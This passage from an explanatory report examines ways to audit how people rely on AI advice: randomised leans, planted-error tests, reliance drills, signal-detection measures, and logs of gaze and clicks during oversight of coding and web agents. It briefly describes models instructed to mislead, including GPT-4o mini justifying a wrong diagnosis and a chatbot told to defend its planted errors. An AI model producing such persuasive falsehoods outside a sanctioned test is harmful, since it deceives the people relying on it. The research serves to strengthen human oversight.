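By the same formula, the trial was too small to settle whether the AI affected the analysts' final recommendations. Each of the 50 analysts made one recommendation, which gives about 25 per arm, enough to detect an effect of 40 points. Reliably detecting an effect of 17 points would have taken about 136 analysts per arm. The non-significant result therefore does not mean that there was no effect.

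Few offices have 100 suitable cases a month, because a coin flip is only fair when both options are defensible, and most applications aren't close. If one case in ten is close, the experiment takes six and a half years instead of eight months. A platform with millions of users could detect a 1-point flip rate within days, but it would then have to decide which of many tiny effects deserve attention.

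The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person resemble each other. Suppose an audit gives each reviewer an AI that always leans one way, each reviewer decides 100 cases, and the correlation between one reviewer's decisions is a modest 0.05. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or nearly 6, so detecting 10 points takes about 2,330 decisions per arm instead of 392. Randomising the AI's lean separately for each case, as the analysts' trial did, avoids most of this increase because each reviewer then appears in both arms and their habits largely cancel out. If the trial's 200 analytical decisions had been fully independent, the confidence interval would have run from roughly 62 to 82 points. The reported interval of 60 to 83 is only slightly wider.

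Researchers can also reduce the sample they need by measuring opinions both before and after the experiment. If people's earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the required sample to 36% of its original size (1 − 0.8²). Even so, an effect of 1 point is hard to tell from zero. With yes-or-no answers and two equal groups, 3,160 people would be enough to detect an effect of about 5 points. The result from Velez and colleagues is best read as "small", because the difference between 1 point and none is too uncertain to rely on.

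For an ordinary organisation, a dedicated exercise makes more sense than a permanent trial on live work. Forty employees who each decide 20 invented borderline cases produce 800 decisions in an afternoon or two, which is enough to detect a difference of 10 points. Because they know it is an exercise, they may take more or less care than usual. The organisation could repeat it once a year, or whenever the supplier changes the model, to see whether the flip rate has shifted.

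### Hidden leans and real users

Invented cases also avoid most of the ethical difficulty. The 50 analysts were volunteers working for a fictional client, so no real farm lost its adviser because of the random assignment. In a live trial, an employer or a software company would hide a preference in a tool that people use for decisions they care about. On Susser and colleagues' account, that is itself a hidden influence, which is what the audit is meant to detect.

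There is a serious case for randomising anyway, because the AI already favours some options. If an unprompted agent picks the same five options nine times out of ten, it influences users in a way that nobody chose and few of them know about. Randomising replaces that influence with one that is at least even-handed. When both options are equally good, no user can expect to be worse off. Medical researchers randomise patients for a similar reason when doctors don't know which of two treatments is better.

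The comparison with medical trials fails on consent. Unlike patients in a trial, people applying to a bank or benefits office would not have agreed to the experiment, even though a random choice would settle part of their application. The people affected may also disagree with the analyst about which options are defensible. A statistician could reasonably weight the cooperative's farms equally or by production, but that choice may decide whether a service useful to the owner of a small farm survives.

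Anthropic has already hidden an experiment from people with a little money at stake. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, for volunteers who each had a $100 budget. The hidden experiment ran in parallel and compared stronger and weaker models as negotiators. Losing a few dollars on a snowboard is acceptable for the sake of what can be learned, but it would be hard to justify a similar experiment on people negotiating a mortgage.

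A live trial could have similar limits. The organisation could restrict it to decisions that are easy to reverse, and have a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice decide each case before anything takes effect. It should never assign the AI a lean towards an option the organisation believes is worse, so it couldn't repeat the September trial on real customers. As in the analysts' trial, the agent should also be allowed to abandon its lean when the data contradict it.

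The organisation could also tell its staff that the assistant will sometimes favour a randomly chosen option over the next six months, without telling them when, and that everyone will see the results at the end. The experiments with writing assistants suggest that this notice might not ruin the measurement, since warnings left the effect about the same. If that holds for professionals at work, an auditor can be largely honest with the people under study and still measure how far they follow the AI. If the notice instead makes reviewers think harder about the AI's advice, the flip rate will be less accurate, but the organisation's decisions will improve.

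## Tests that plant errors or take the AI away

A flip rate measures how often people follow the AI's preference, but not whether they make worse decisions because of it. An auditor can test this when the task has a correct answer. In a planted-error test, the auditor deliberately gives people wrong AI output and records whether they notice. The auditor can also have people do the same task with and without the AI and compare the results.

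Researchers can plant errors to see what people do when the AI fails, which may happen too rarely in ordinary work to study. They can also take the AI away to see what people would have done without it. Each test is weak alone, because someone who accepts a planted error might have made the same mistake unaided, and comparing average scores with and without the AI can hide new mistakes, as it did for office B.

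Both depend on an answer key, so neither would work for a choice like how to weight the cooperative's farms.

### Film trivia and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) combined the two designs in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could use an AI model and others worked alone. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of the questions wrong.

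In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers and found a wider gap, 44% versus 3%. In the last experiment, the wrong answer appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it, much as AI summaries now appear in search results. With no money at stake, people without the AI declined 35% of the questions, and people shown its answer declined 1%.

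People with the AI therefore answered more questions but got fewer right. With no money at stake, they answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so the AI must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling in blanks. One experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of the fourth experiment, which reminded these participants of the payment rule at every question. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

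| Condition | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Playing for money helped a little. Participants with the AI consulted it for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they overrode it more often. But at these rates they would still have lost about 36 cents each on average, against 3 cents for people working alone. Declining every question would have cost nothing. Money also had little effect on their confidence. In the experiment that measured confidence, people playing for money averaged 73.5 with the AI and 37.7 without it, so access to the AI still nearly doubled it.

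If an office had only a log of the answers, and no money was at stake, the log would contain 98 answers per 100 questions from people with the AI and 68 from people without it. A manager could easily conclude that the AI had made staff more productive. Marking the answers would expose the errors, but not which errors came from people who would have said "I don't know" without the AI, because the log records only the answers people gave.

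In an office, the equivalent of "I don't know" is a referral to a specialist or a request for a missing document. An organisation can count these referrals and requests with the AI on and off without an answer key, but it needs one to tell whether a fall is harmful.

Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in abstentions can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The three leading models they tried all failed on the question about Monica's vehicle but often got the others right, so a person used to a good assistant had some reason to trust this one. The experiments show the harm that habit does when the assistant is bad. No one has yet tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

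### Wrong advice for doctors

Medical researchers were planting errors before chatbots became common. The best-known example is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

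| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the damage from wrong ratings because they are measured against correct ratings rather than unaided reading. If inexperienced readers would have got 60% right alone, correct ratings raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. The AI was also simulated, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

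Experience protected doctors more in a later study. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in about half the readings. Residents early in their training recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). The cases were written reports that already described the evidence against the AI, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to find it in an image. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points, which a trained reader is likely to notice.

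Training in AI may protect physicians from its errors less than training in their specialty does. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given a version without them.

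Researchers can also study how people respond to mistakes the AI makes on its own. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. Among 5,264 assisted readings, 12 (0.2%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the rate of harm when the AI was wrong was 10%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. This figure also understates how often they did so when the AI was wrong, because the 560 include every case in which it was right.

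The share of decisions that an AI spoils is roughly its error rate multiplied by the rate at which people follow it when it is wrong. A planted-error test measures only the second rate. An organisation has to get the first from the AI's record on real cases. If the AI is rarely wrong, it may spoil very few decisions even when people follow most of the planted errors.

### Keeping a right answer

A fair measure of reliance needs the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer for each case. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) shows how to use these to calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the two rates worked out earlier for office B.

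*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for 46 physicians who answered 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows where the gain came from.

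| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The first row gives relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance. Physicians kept about two thirds of their correct answers when CORA's advice contradicted them, so they were not deferring blindly. They abandoned 23 correct answers in all, but CORA's advice had matched six of them, so following bad advice can't explain those six changes.

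CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. Physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time than they did by weighing its answers (82.6%). A higher score with AI therefore doesn't show that anyone is checking the AI's answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI floor" for the success rate of the best low-effort strategy, such as pasting in the AI's answer. If the floor is c and a person with the AI succeeds at rate P, the result carries only 1 − c/P of the information about that person that it would carry with no floor. With a floor of 80% and a success rate of 90%, that is 11%. Planting an error lowers the floor to zero for anyone who simply copies, which is a good reason to plant errors even in a test that also takes the AI away.

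When CORA was wrong and physicians judged that none of its sources supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who found CORA convincing may have read its sources more generously. Even so, an auditor who plants only errors without apparent support will probably overestimate how well people resist the AI's mistakes.

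### Reliance drills

These experiments took place outside ordinary work. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting errors in the workplace, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails. They too define over-reliance by comparison with what the person would have done alone, but they count even an attempt to follow the advice as over-reliance, so an investigator can step in before the advice has any effect.

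In one of their examples, an AI drafts replies to patients at a clinic, and doctors edit or send them. A drill there would go as follows.

1. The investigator chooses a mistake that makes the draft worse than the doctor's own work would be, without being obvious. In a medical email, any error that could harm the patient qualifies. Where speed also counts, a slightly flawed draft may still be worth having, so the investigator can plant errors of varying severity and see which ones get through.
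2. The investigator assesses what could go wrong. The clinic can set its email system to block sending during a drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a message is urgent. In some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.
3. The system plants the error, perhaps in one email in a thousand, and records whether the doctor reports it or tries to send it. Someone can edit the draft by hand, or instruct the model to mislead. With such an instruction, GPT-4o mini gave a convincing explanation for the wrong heart condition in an exam question that it normally answered correctly.
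4. The drill stops when the doctor reports the error or tries to send the email. The investigator checks that nothing false has reached a patient and explains the drill to the doctor, including that the AI is often right.
5. A doctor who missed the error gets a warning at first, and training if it keeps happening. If many doctors miss errors, the clinic should change how it uses the AI.

The record should also include the original draft, so the system can restore it, and how long the doctor had the email open. Time on screen is weak evidence of reading, but it helps distinguish a doctor who looked and missed the error from one who didn't look.

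A doctor who fails a drill isn't necessarily over-reliant under Hunter and colleagues' definition, because the doctor might have made the same mistake without the AI. They call such a doctor only "potentially over-reliant". To establish over-reliance, the clinic would also need doctors to answer similar emails without the AI.

One drill per thousand emails also gives very little data about any one person. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would receive about 12 drills in a working year. If the doctor caught nine, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from 43% to 95%, which is too wide to justify disciplining or praising anyone. Forty such doctors would receive about 500 drills, enough to estimate the clinic's overall detection rate to within about 4 percentage points if the drills were independent.

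Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but they report no trial results. Airports are a better source of evidence from daily use.

### Fake guns in real luggage

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice or feedback, and people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate on these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

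Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 of these images from a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners considered 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in trays unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected into bags.

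Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The rate is still useful for comparisons, since screeners who do better on projected threats also do better in a separate certification test. Similarly, a clinic whose doctors catch 88% of the errors planted in an AI drill shouldn't assume that they catch 88% of the AI's own errors. But if the clinic keeps using comparable errors, a drop to 70% after a software update would suggest that its doctors have become worse at catching them.

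Tests like this are also easier to make safe at airports. The projected gun isn't in the bag, so missing it endangers no one. A planted error in an email to a patient replaces correct advice with false advice, and only the block on sending keeps it from reaching the patient.

The airport hit rate has another weakness, which is that it ignores false alarms. A screener who stopped every bag would score 100%.

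### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer can miss an error because they can't tell good output from bad, or because they can but are reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates the reviewer's sensitivity (how well they tell good output from bad) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before objecting). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

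The calculation uses the hit rate H, the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing. The value of c is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object and negative when they object readily. The table gives results for an invented reviewer who checks 100 faulty and 100 correct drafts.

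| Reviewer | Faulty drafts rejected | Correct drafts rejected | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the AI for long | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Later, if slower to object | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, if worse at telling drafts apart | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A test made up only of planted errors would give 69% in both later cases. The cases differ in their false alarms, so an auditor has to include correct drafts and count how many the reviewer rejects. The two cases need different remedies. Someone who is reluctant to object may need only a reminder of the harm a missed error can do, while someone who can no longer tell correct drafts from flawed ones needs training, more time or better access to the source documents.

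AI could raise the accounts clerk's criterion or lower the clerk's sensitivity. A month of good drafts could raise the criterion by teaching the clerk to expect good drafts. An AI summary that leaves out the supplier's new bank account number lowers sensitivity by removing evidence the clerk needs. A tool that highlighted the new number would raise sensitivity.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone and others with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence, with a decision criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone, but neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly. People who could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation had about the same criterion as people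 working alone.

Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, which may be too harsh. In their model, the baseline criterion was 1.16, which is very cautious, so the recommendations moved people towards neutral. They also write that experts were just as susceptible, but these experts were members of the public who knew more about the task.

Doctors may shift in a similar way. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI, while very experienced readers didn't change. The inexperienced readers seem to have lowered their criterion for reporting an aneurysm, though results from aneurysm-free scans alone can't rule out a loss of sensitivity.

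No single criterion is right for every job. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking this way and concludes that people should accept advice more readily when the AI is more accurate than they are, and that a neutral criterion is best when the two are about equal. The best criterion also depends on how common errors are and what they cost:

best c = ln[(share correct × cost of a needless objection) ÷ (share faulty × cost of a missed error)] ÷ d′

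Suppose the reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 checks drafts of which 1% are faulty. If a missed error does as much harm as a needless objection, the best criterion is ln(99) ÷ 2, or about 2.3, and the reviewer should reject only about 10% of the faulty drafts. If a missed error does 99 times as much harm, the best criterion is zero and the reviewer should reject 84% of them. A low detection rate can therefore be sensible when errors are rare and do little harm, so an auditor should agree with the organisation on how harmful each kind of mistake is before calling the rate a failure.

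### Rare errors and wary staff

The same formula explains why test results may not carry over to ordinary work. If half the drafts in a test are faulty, a sensible reviewer objects more readily than in a job where one in a hundred is faulty. Medical test sets often have this problem. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined the effect of high cancer prevalence using a set of mammography examinations in which half showed cancer, far more than in routine screening. A test with a realistic error rate avoids this problem but needs thousands of drafts to include a few dozen errors.

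Staff also look harder when they expect a drill, so an organisation that drills once a year in an announced week measures them at their most careful. Unannounced drills throughout the year make the extra care part of normal work, which is much of the purpose of threat image projection. The detection rate then describes reviewers who know that drills happen, and it will stop being accurate if the drills end.

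Convincing errors are hard to invent. A model told to mislead may not make the mistakes it makes by accident, and an error that a manager thinks is subtle may be obvious to the staff. An organisation can reuse real AI errors found in later checks, but this leaves out the errors that nobody has found. Long written answers are harder to use in these tests because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out, they can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A reviewer who rewrites a whole paragraph may also remove the planted error without noticing it.

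Drills can also do harm even when they work as planned. A reviewer who has missed a few planted errors may start rejecting good advice, which would show up as false alarms on correct drafts. Hunter and colleagues also warn that staff may become anxious or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. For most offices, a separate exercise on copies of old cases, with half done without the AI, is again safer. Live drills make sense only where the system can hold every affected output until someone has restored the correct version.

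## Measuring attention and checking while people work with AI

A planted-error test shows who missed a mistake, but not whether they read the draft closely or barely looked at it. Records of what people do between seeing the AI's output and accepting it can help distinguish these cases. Ordinary software can log clicks, typing and the files a person opens. Eye trackers can record gaze, and watches and skin sensors can record bodily signals.

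| Record | What researchers usually take it to indicate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | What the person is attending to | Staring at a line without taking it in |
| Pauses | Reading or thinking | A phone call, or waiting for the AI |
| Scrolling | Reading if slow, skimming if fast | Looking for a familiar place on the page |
| Sources opened | Checking the AI's claims | Habit |
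| Tests run | Looking for faults | Repeating a test that the work has already passed |
| Edits to the AI's text | Independent judgement | Cosmetic changes |
| Heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size | Effort, stress or alertness | Coffee, a warm room, a brighter screen |

Edits are easiest to interpret with a baseline. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story and measured how closely each answer resembled the same AI suggestion. They included answers by people who had never seen the suggestion, because any two people writing about one story will share some words. People who saw a complete suggested answer wrote answers closer to it in wording and sentiment. This is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether the writers had thought about what they borrowed.

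### Thirty-six programmers and a silent defect

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to connect such records with whether people catch an AI agent's mistakes. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it. Some had done so deliberately, because little was at stake or the AI had done well before. Others realised only afterwards, one of them on finding that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist. The signs the users described were ambiguous. A short prompt can reflect laziness or efficiency, and a long conversation can consist of little more than telling the agent to try again.

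In the main study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. They wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not catch. In the remaining two, the defect was visible because the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

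One silent defect was in a billing function that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund does reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which they rated from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is the checking an observer can see, such as rereading the requirements, running tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether the person found and fixed the defect. The three diverged. Nearly all participants checked something, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%).

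| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. Judged by the number of logged checks, 65 of the 71 cases would have passed, more than twice as many as should have. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, proof of the defect was on the screen, but the participant didn't recognize it.

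Participants' confidence ratings did not help show whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

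The clearest behavioural difference was time. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of this gap may be time spent fixing the defect and testing the repair, so setting a minimum review time might slow approvals without catching more defects. Participants also went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% where they didn't, which is consistent with reading and thinking. Typing speed and cursor speed made no difference.

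Across all the silent-defect tasks, successful participants made fewer eye fixations per minute than unsuccessful ones (147 against 167). But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. The first pattern may therefore have reflected differences between people rather than between good and bad checking. After adjusting for such differences, Dissanayake and colleagues estimated that a higher fixation rate multiplied the odds of success by 1.67, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 3.22, which is compatible with no effect. They estimated that more time on task multiplied the odds by 5.32, with an interval from 2.50 to 11.35. The watch's measurements did not distinguish success from failure.

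A visible failure may have briefly made people more alert. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they did one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so the result justifies a larger study but is too weak to base a drill schedule on.

The overall success rate also depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, because success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The tasks were short exercises with nothing real at stake, and one participant gave this as a reason for not trying harder.

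### Distrust and visual attention

People might react to an AI's mistake before they consciously decide to object. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, looked for such a reaction in visual attention. They use "healthy distrust" to mean a careful attitude that stops short of rejecting the AI altogether. They didn't use an eye tracker, because people can attend to something without looking straight at it.

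In their main experiment, they analysed data from 49 students who had learned to sort line drawings into two types. Each trial showed two drawings with a label, presented as AI advice, that was right for both drawings, one or neither. The drawings flickered one after the other, and the students said which had flickered first, then judged the label. The method assumes that the brain registers a flicker sooner when the drawing gets more attention.

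The calculation uses the student's attentional capacity C, meaning how many flickers they could process per second, and the weight w, the share of that capacity that goes to one of the drawings. That drawing has a processing speed of v₁ = C × w and the other has v₂ = C × (1 − w). If the first drawing flickers t seconds before the second, the chance that the student gets the order right is

P = 1 − e^(−v₁t) + e^(−v₁t) × v₁ ÷ (v₁ + v₂)

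The part before the plus sign is the chance that the student registers the first flicker before the second one starts. The rest covers cases where the student is still processing both flickers and registers the first one sooner.

If wrong labels aroused suspicion, wrongly labelled drawings should have received more than half of the attention. They received 50% (interval 49% to 51%). Capacity did seem to fall, from 112 flickers per second when both labels were right to 106 when both were wrong, but the interval for the difference included zero (−2.1 to 14). Even if the drop is real, by the formula it would lower accuracy only from 80% to 79%, given equal weights and flickers one screen frame (about 17 milliseconds) apart. The size of a student's drop was also unrelated to how well they judged the labels (r = 0.04).

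The students knew that no AI had produced the labels, because many people in the recruitment pool had already taken part in studies that deceived them about this. So the experiment is a better test of whether errors attract attention than of whether people distrust AI. It still gives an auditor no reason to expect distrust to show in visual attention.

Combining several signals has given better results. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, recorded gaze, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature while 40 people read health information in a laboratory. A machine-learning model using these data correctly predicted whether a reader would report high or low trust 73% of the time.

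This is too weak for judging individuals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees trust an AI too much, and the model classifies 73% of each group correctly. It would flag 73 of the 100 and also 243 of the other 900, so more than three quarters of the people flagged would be flagged wrongly. Sun and colleagues also hope that such signals could expose trust that people don't report, but the model was trained to reproduce what readers said about their trust, so its output can't establish that those reports are wrong.

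It is also unclear whether the signals are specific to trust. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) linked pupil size and electrical brain activity to how accurate a music recommender was, how much listeners expected to like a song and how far the song differed from that expectation. A widening pupil could mean that a listener is losing trust in the recommender or that a song was better than they expected.

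### Copying, scrolling and switching pages

Mouse and keyboard records need no special equipment. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected these records from 77 people who worked with a chatbot containing planted errors. Participants ranked items for survival on the moon and in the desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the survival task, the researchers measured over-reliance by comparing each person's results with and without the chatbot. For the other two tasks, they counted the planted errors left in the final answer.

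They cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group windows with similar sequences of actions. This produced 154 groups. They kept the 54 whose link with over-reliance also held in data set aside for testing, and 18 of these were associated with clearly high or low over-reliance. From the groups they described five patterns:

- **Copying.** In the trip task, over-reliant users copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Others did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
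- **Reading the task first.** Slow scrolling through the instructions at the start never appeared in a group with high over-reliance.
- **Going back to the chatbot.** Some over-reliant users returned to its answer for each item they ranked, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds. Others read it once and then ranked the items themselves.
- **Editing.** Over-reliant users scrolled quickly to a large area and pasted a long text, while others placed the cursor precisely and changed words.
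- **Hesitating.** Nine people paused, questioned the chatbot about its answer and then accepted it anyway.

The last pattern would look like careful checking in a log, because the user paused and asked a follow-up question. One such user reported disagreeing with the chatbot until it convinced them. Asking the chatbot to defend its answer was a poor check because the researchers had instructed it to stick to its errors.

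The copying pattern is less surprising, because someone who pastes a text without editing it keeps its errors, so the behaviour is partly over-reliance itself rather than a separate sign of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same patterns, and that they have too little data to build a predictive model. The number of windows overstates the amount of data, since a new window starts every second and one person's 15-minute task yields almost 900. For now, the patterns could help an auditor choose which sessions to examine, but not determine which employees are over-reliant.

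### Watching the agent work

If people miss errors because they see only the finished work, showing them each step might help. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PISTA, an experimental agent for Excel. PISTA stops whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It explains what it did, shows the formula and the cells involved, and lets the user ask questions or correct that step alone. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes those steps and keeps the old version for comparison.

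Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and another with an ordinary agent that made all its changes and then summarised them. They completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% without it. But they understood the work better with PISTA, and their explanations of what the agent had done contained 4.4 relevant points on average, compared with 2.9 for the ordinary agent. They also felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 reported a stronger sense of ownership.

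Many participants also trusted PISTA more, and one said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking it. Sabouri and colleagues describe this kind of trust as calibrated, but calibrated trust should rise and fall with the quality of the work, and here trust rose while the success rate stayed at about half.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found much the same with an agent that browses the web. In the last of their three studies, 12 people judged whether the agent's answers were correct. For half of the answers they saw the usual list of steps and screenshots, and for the rest they also saw what the task required, what the agent had assumed and where to find the evidence for each point. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the usual display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements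 out of 48. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 3.6 out of 7 with the usual display and 4.8 with the new one.

An earlier study by the same team suggests why. Twelve people tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the two displays weren't tested on an equal mix of tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart mainly shows the agent's plan, and a sensible plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out.

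Showing people evidence for the answer may work a little better. In *HANSEL* (2026), people judging a web agent's answers were right 82.1% of the time when the relevant evidence was picked out for them, and 75.0% of the time when it wasn't. For wrong answers, the figures were 67.9% and 60.7%. The overall difference was not statistically significant.

All three comparisons favour seeing the process, by 3, 4 and 7 percentage points, so it may improve judgement slightly, but none was large enough to confirm this. The increase in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers is also uncertain, since its interval only just excludes zero, but it is a good reason not to accept "staff can see every step" as proof of oversight. An organisation that buys such an interface should test it with planted errors.

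### Brain activity during essay writing

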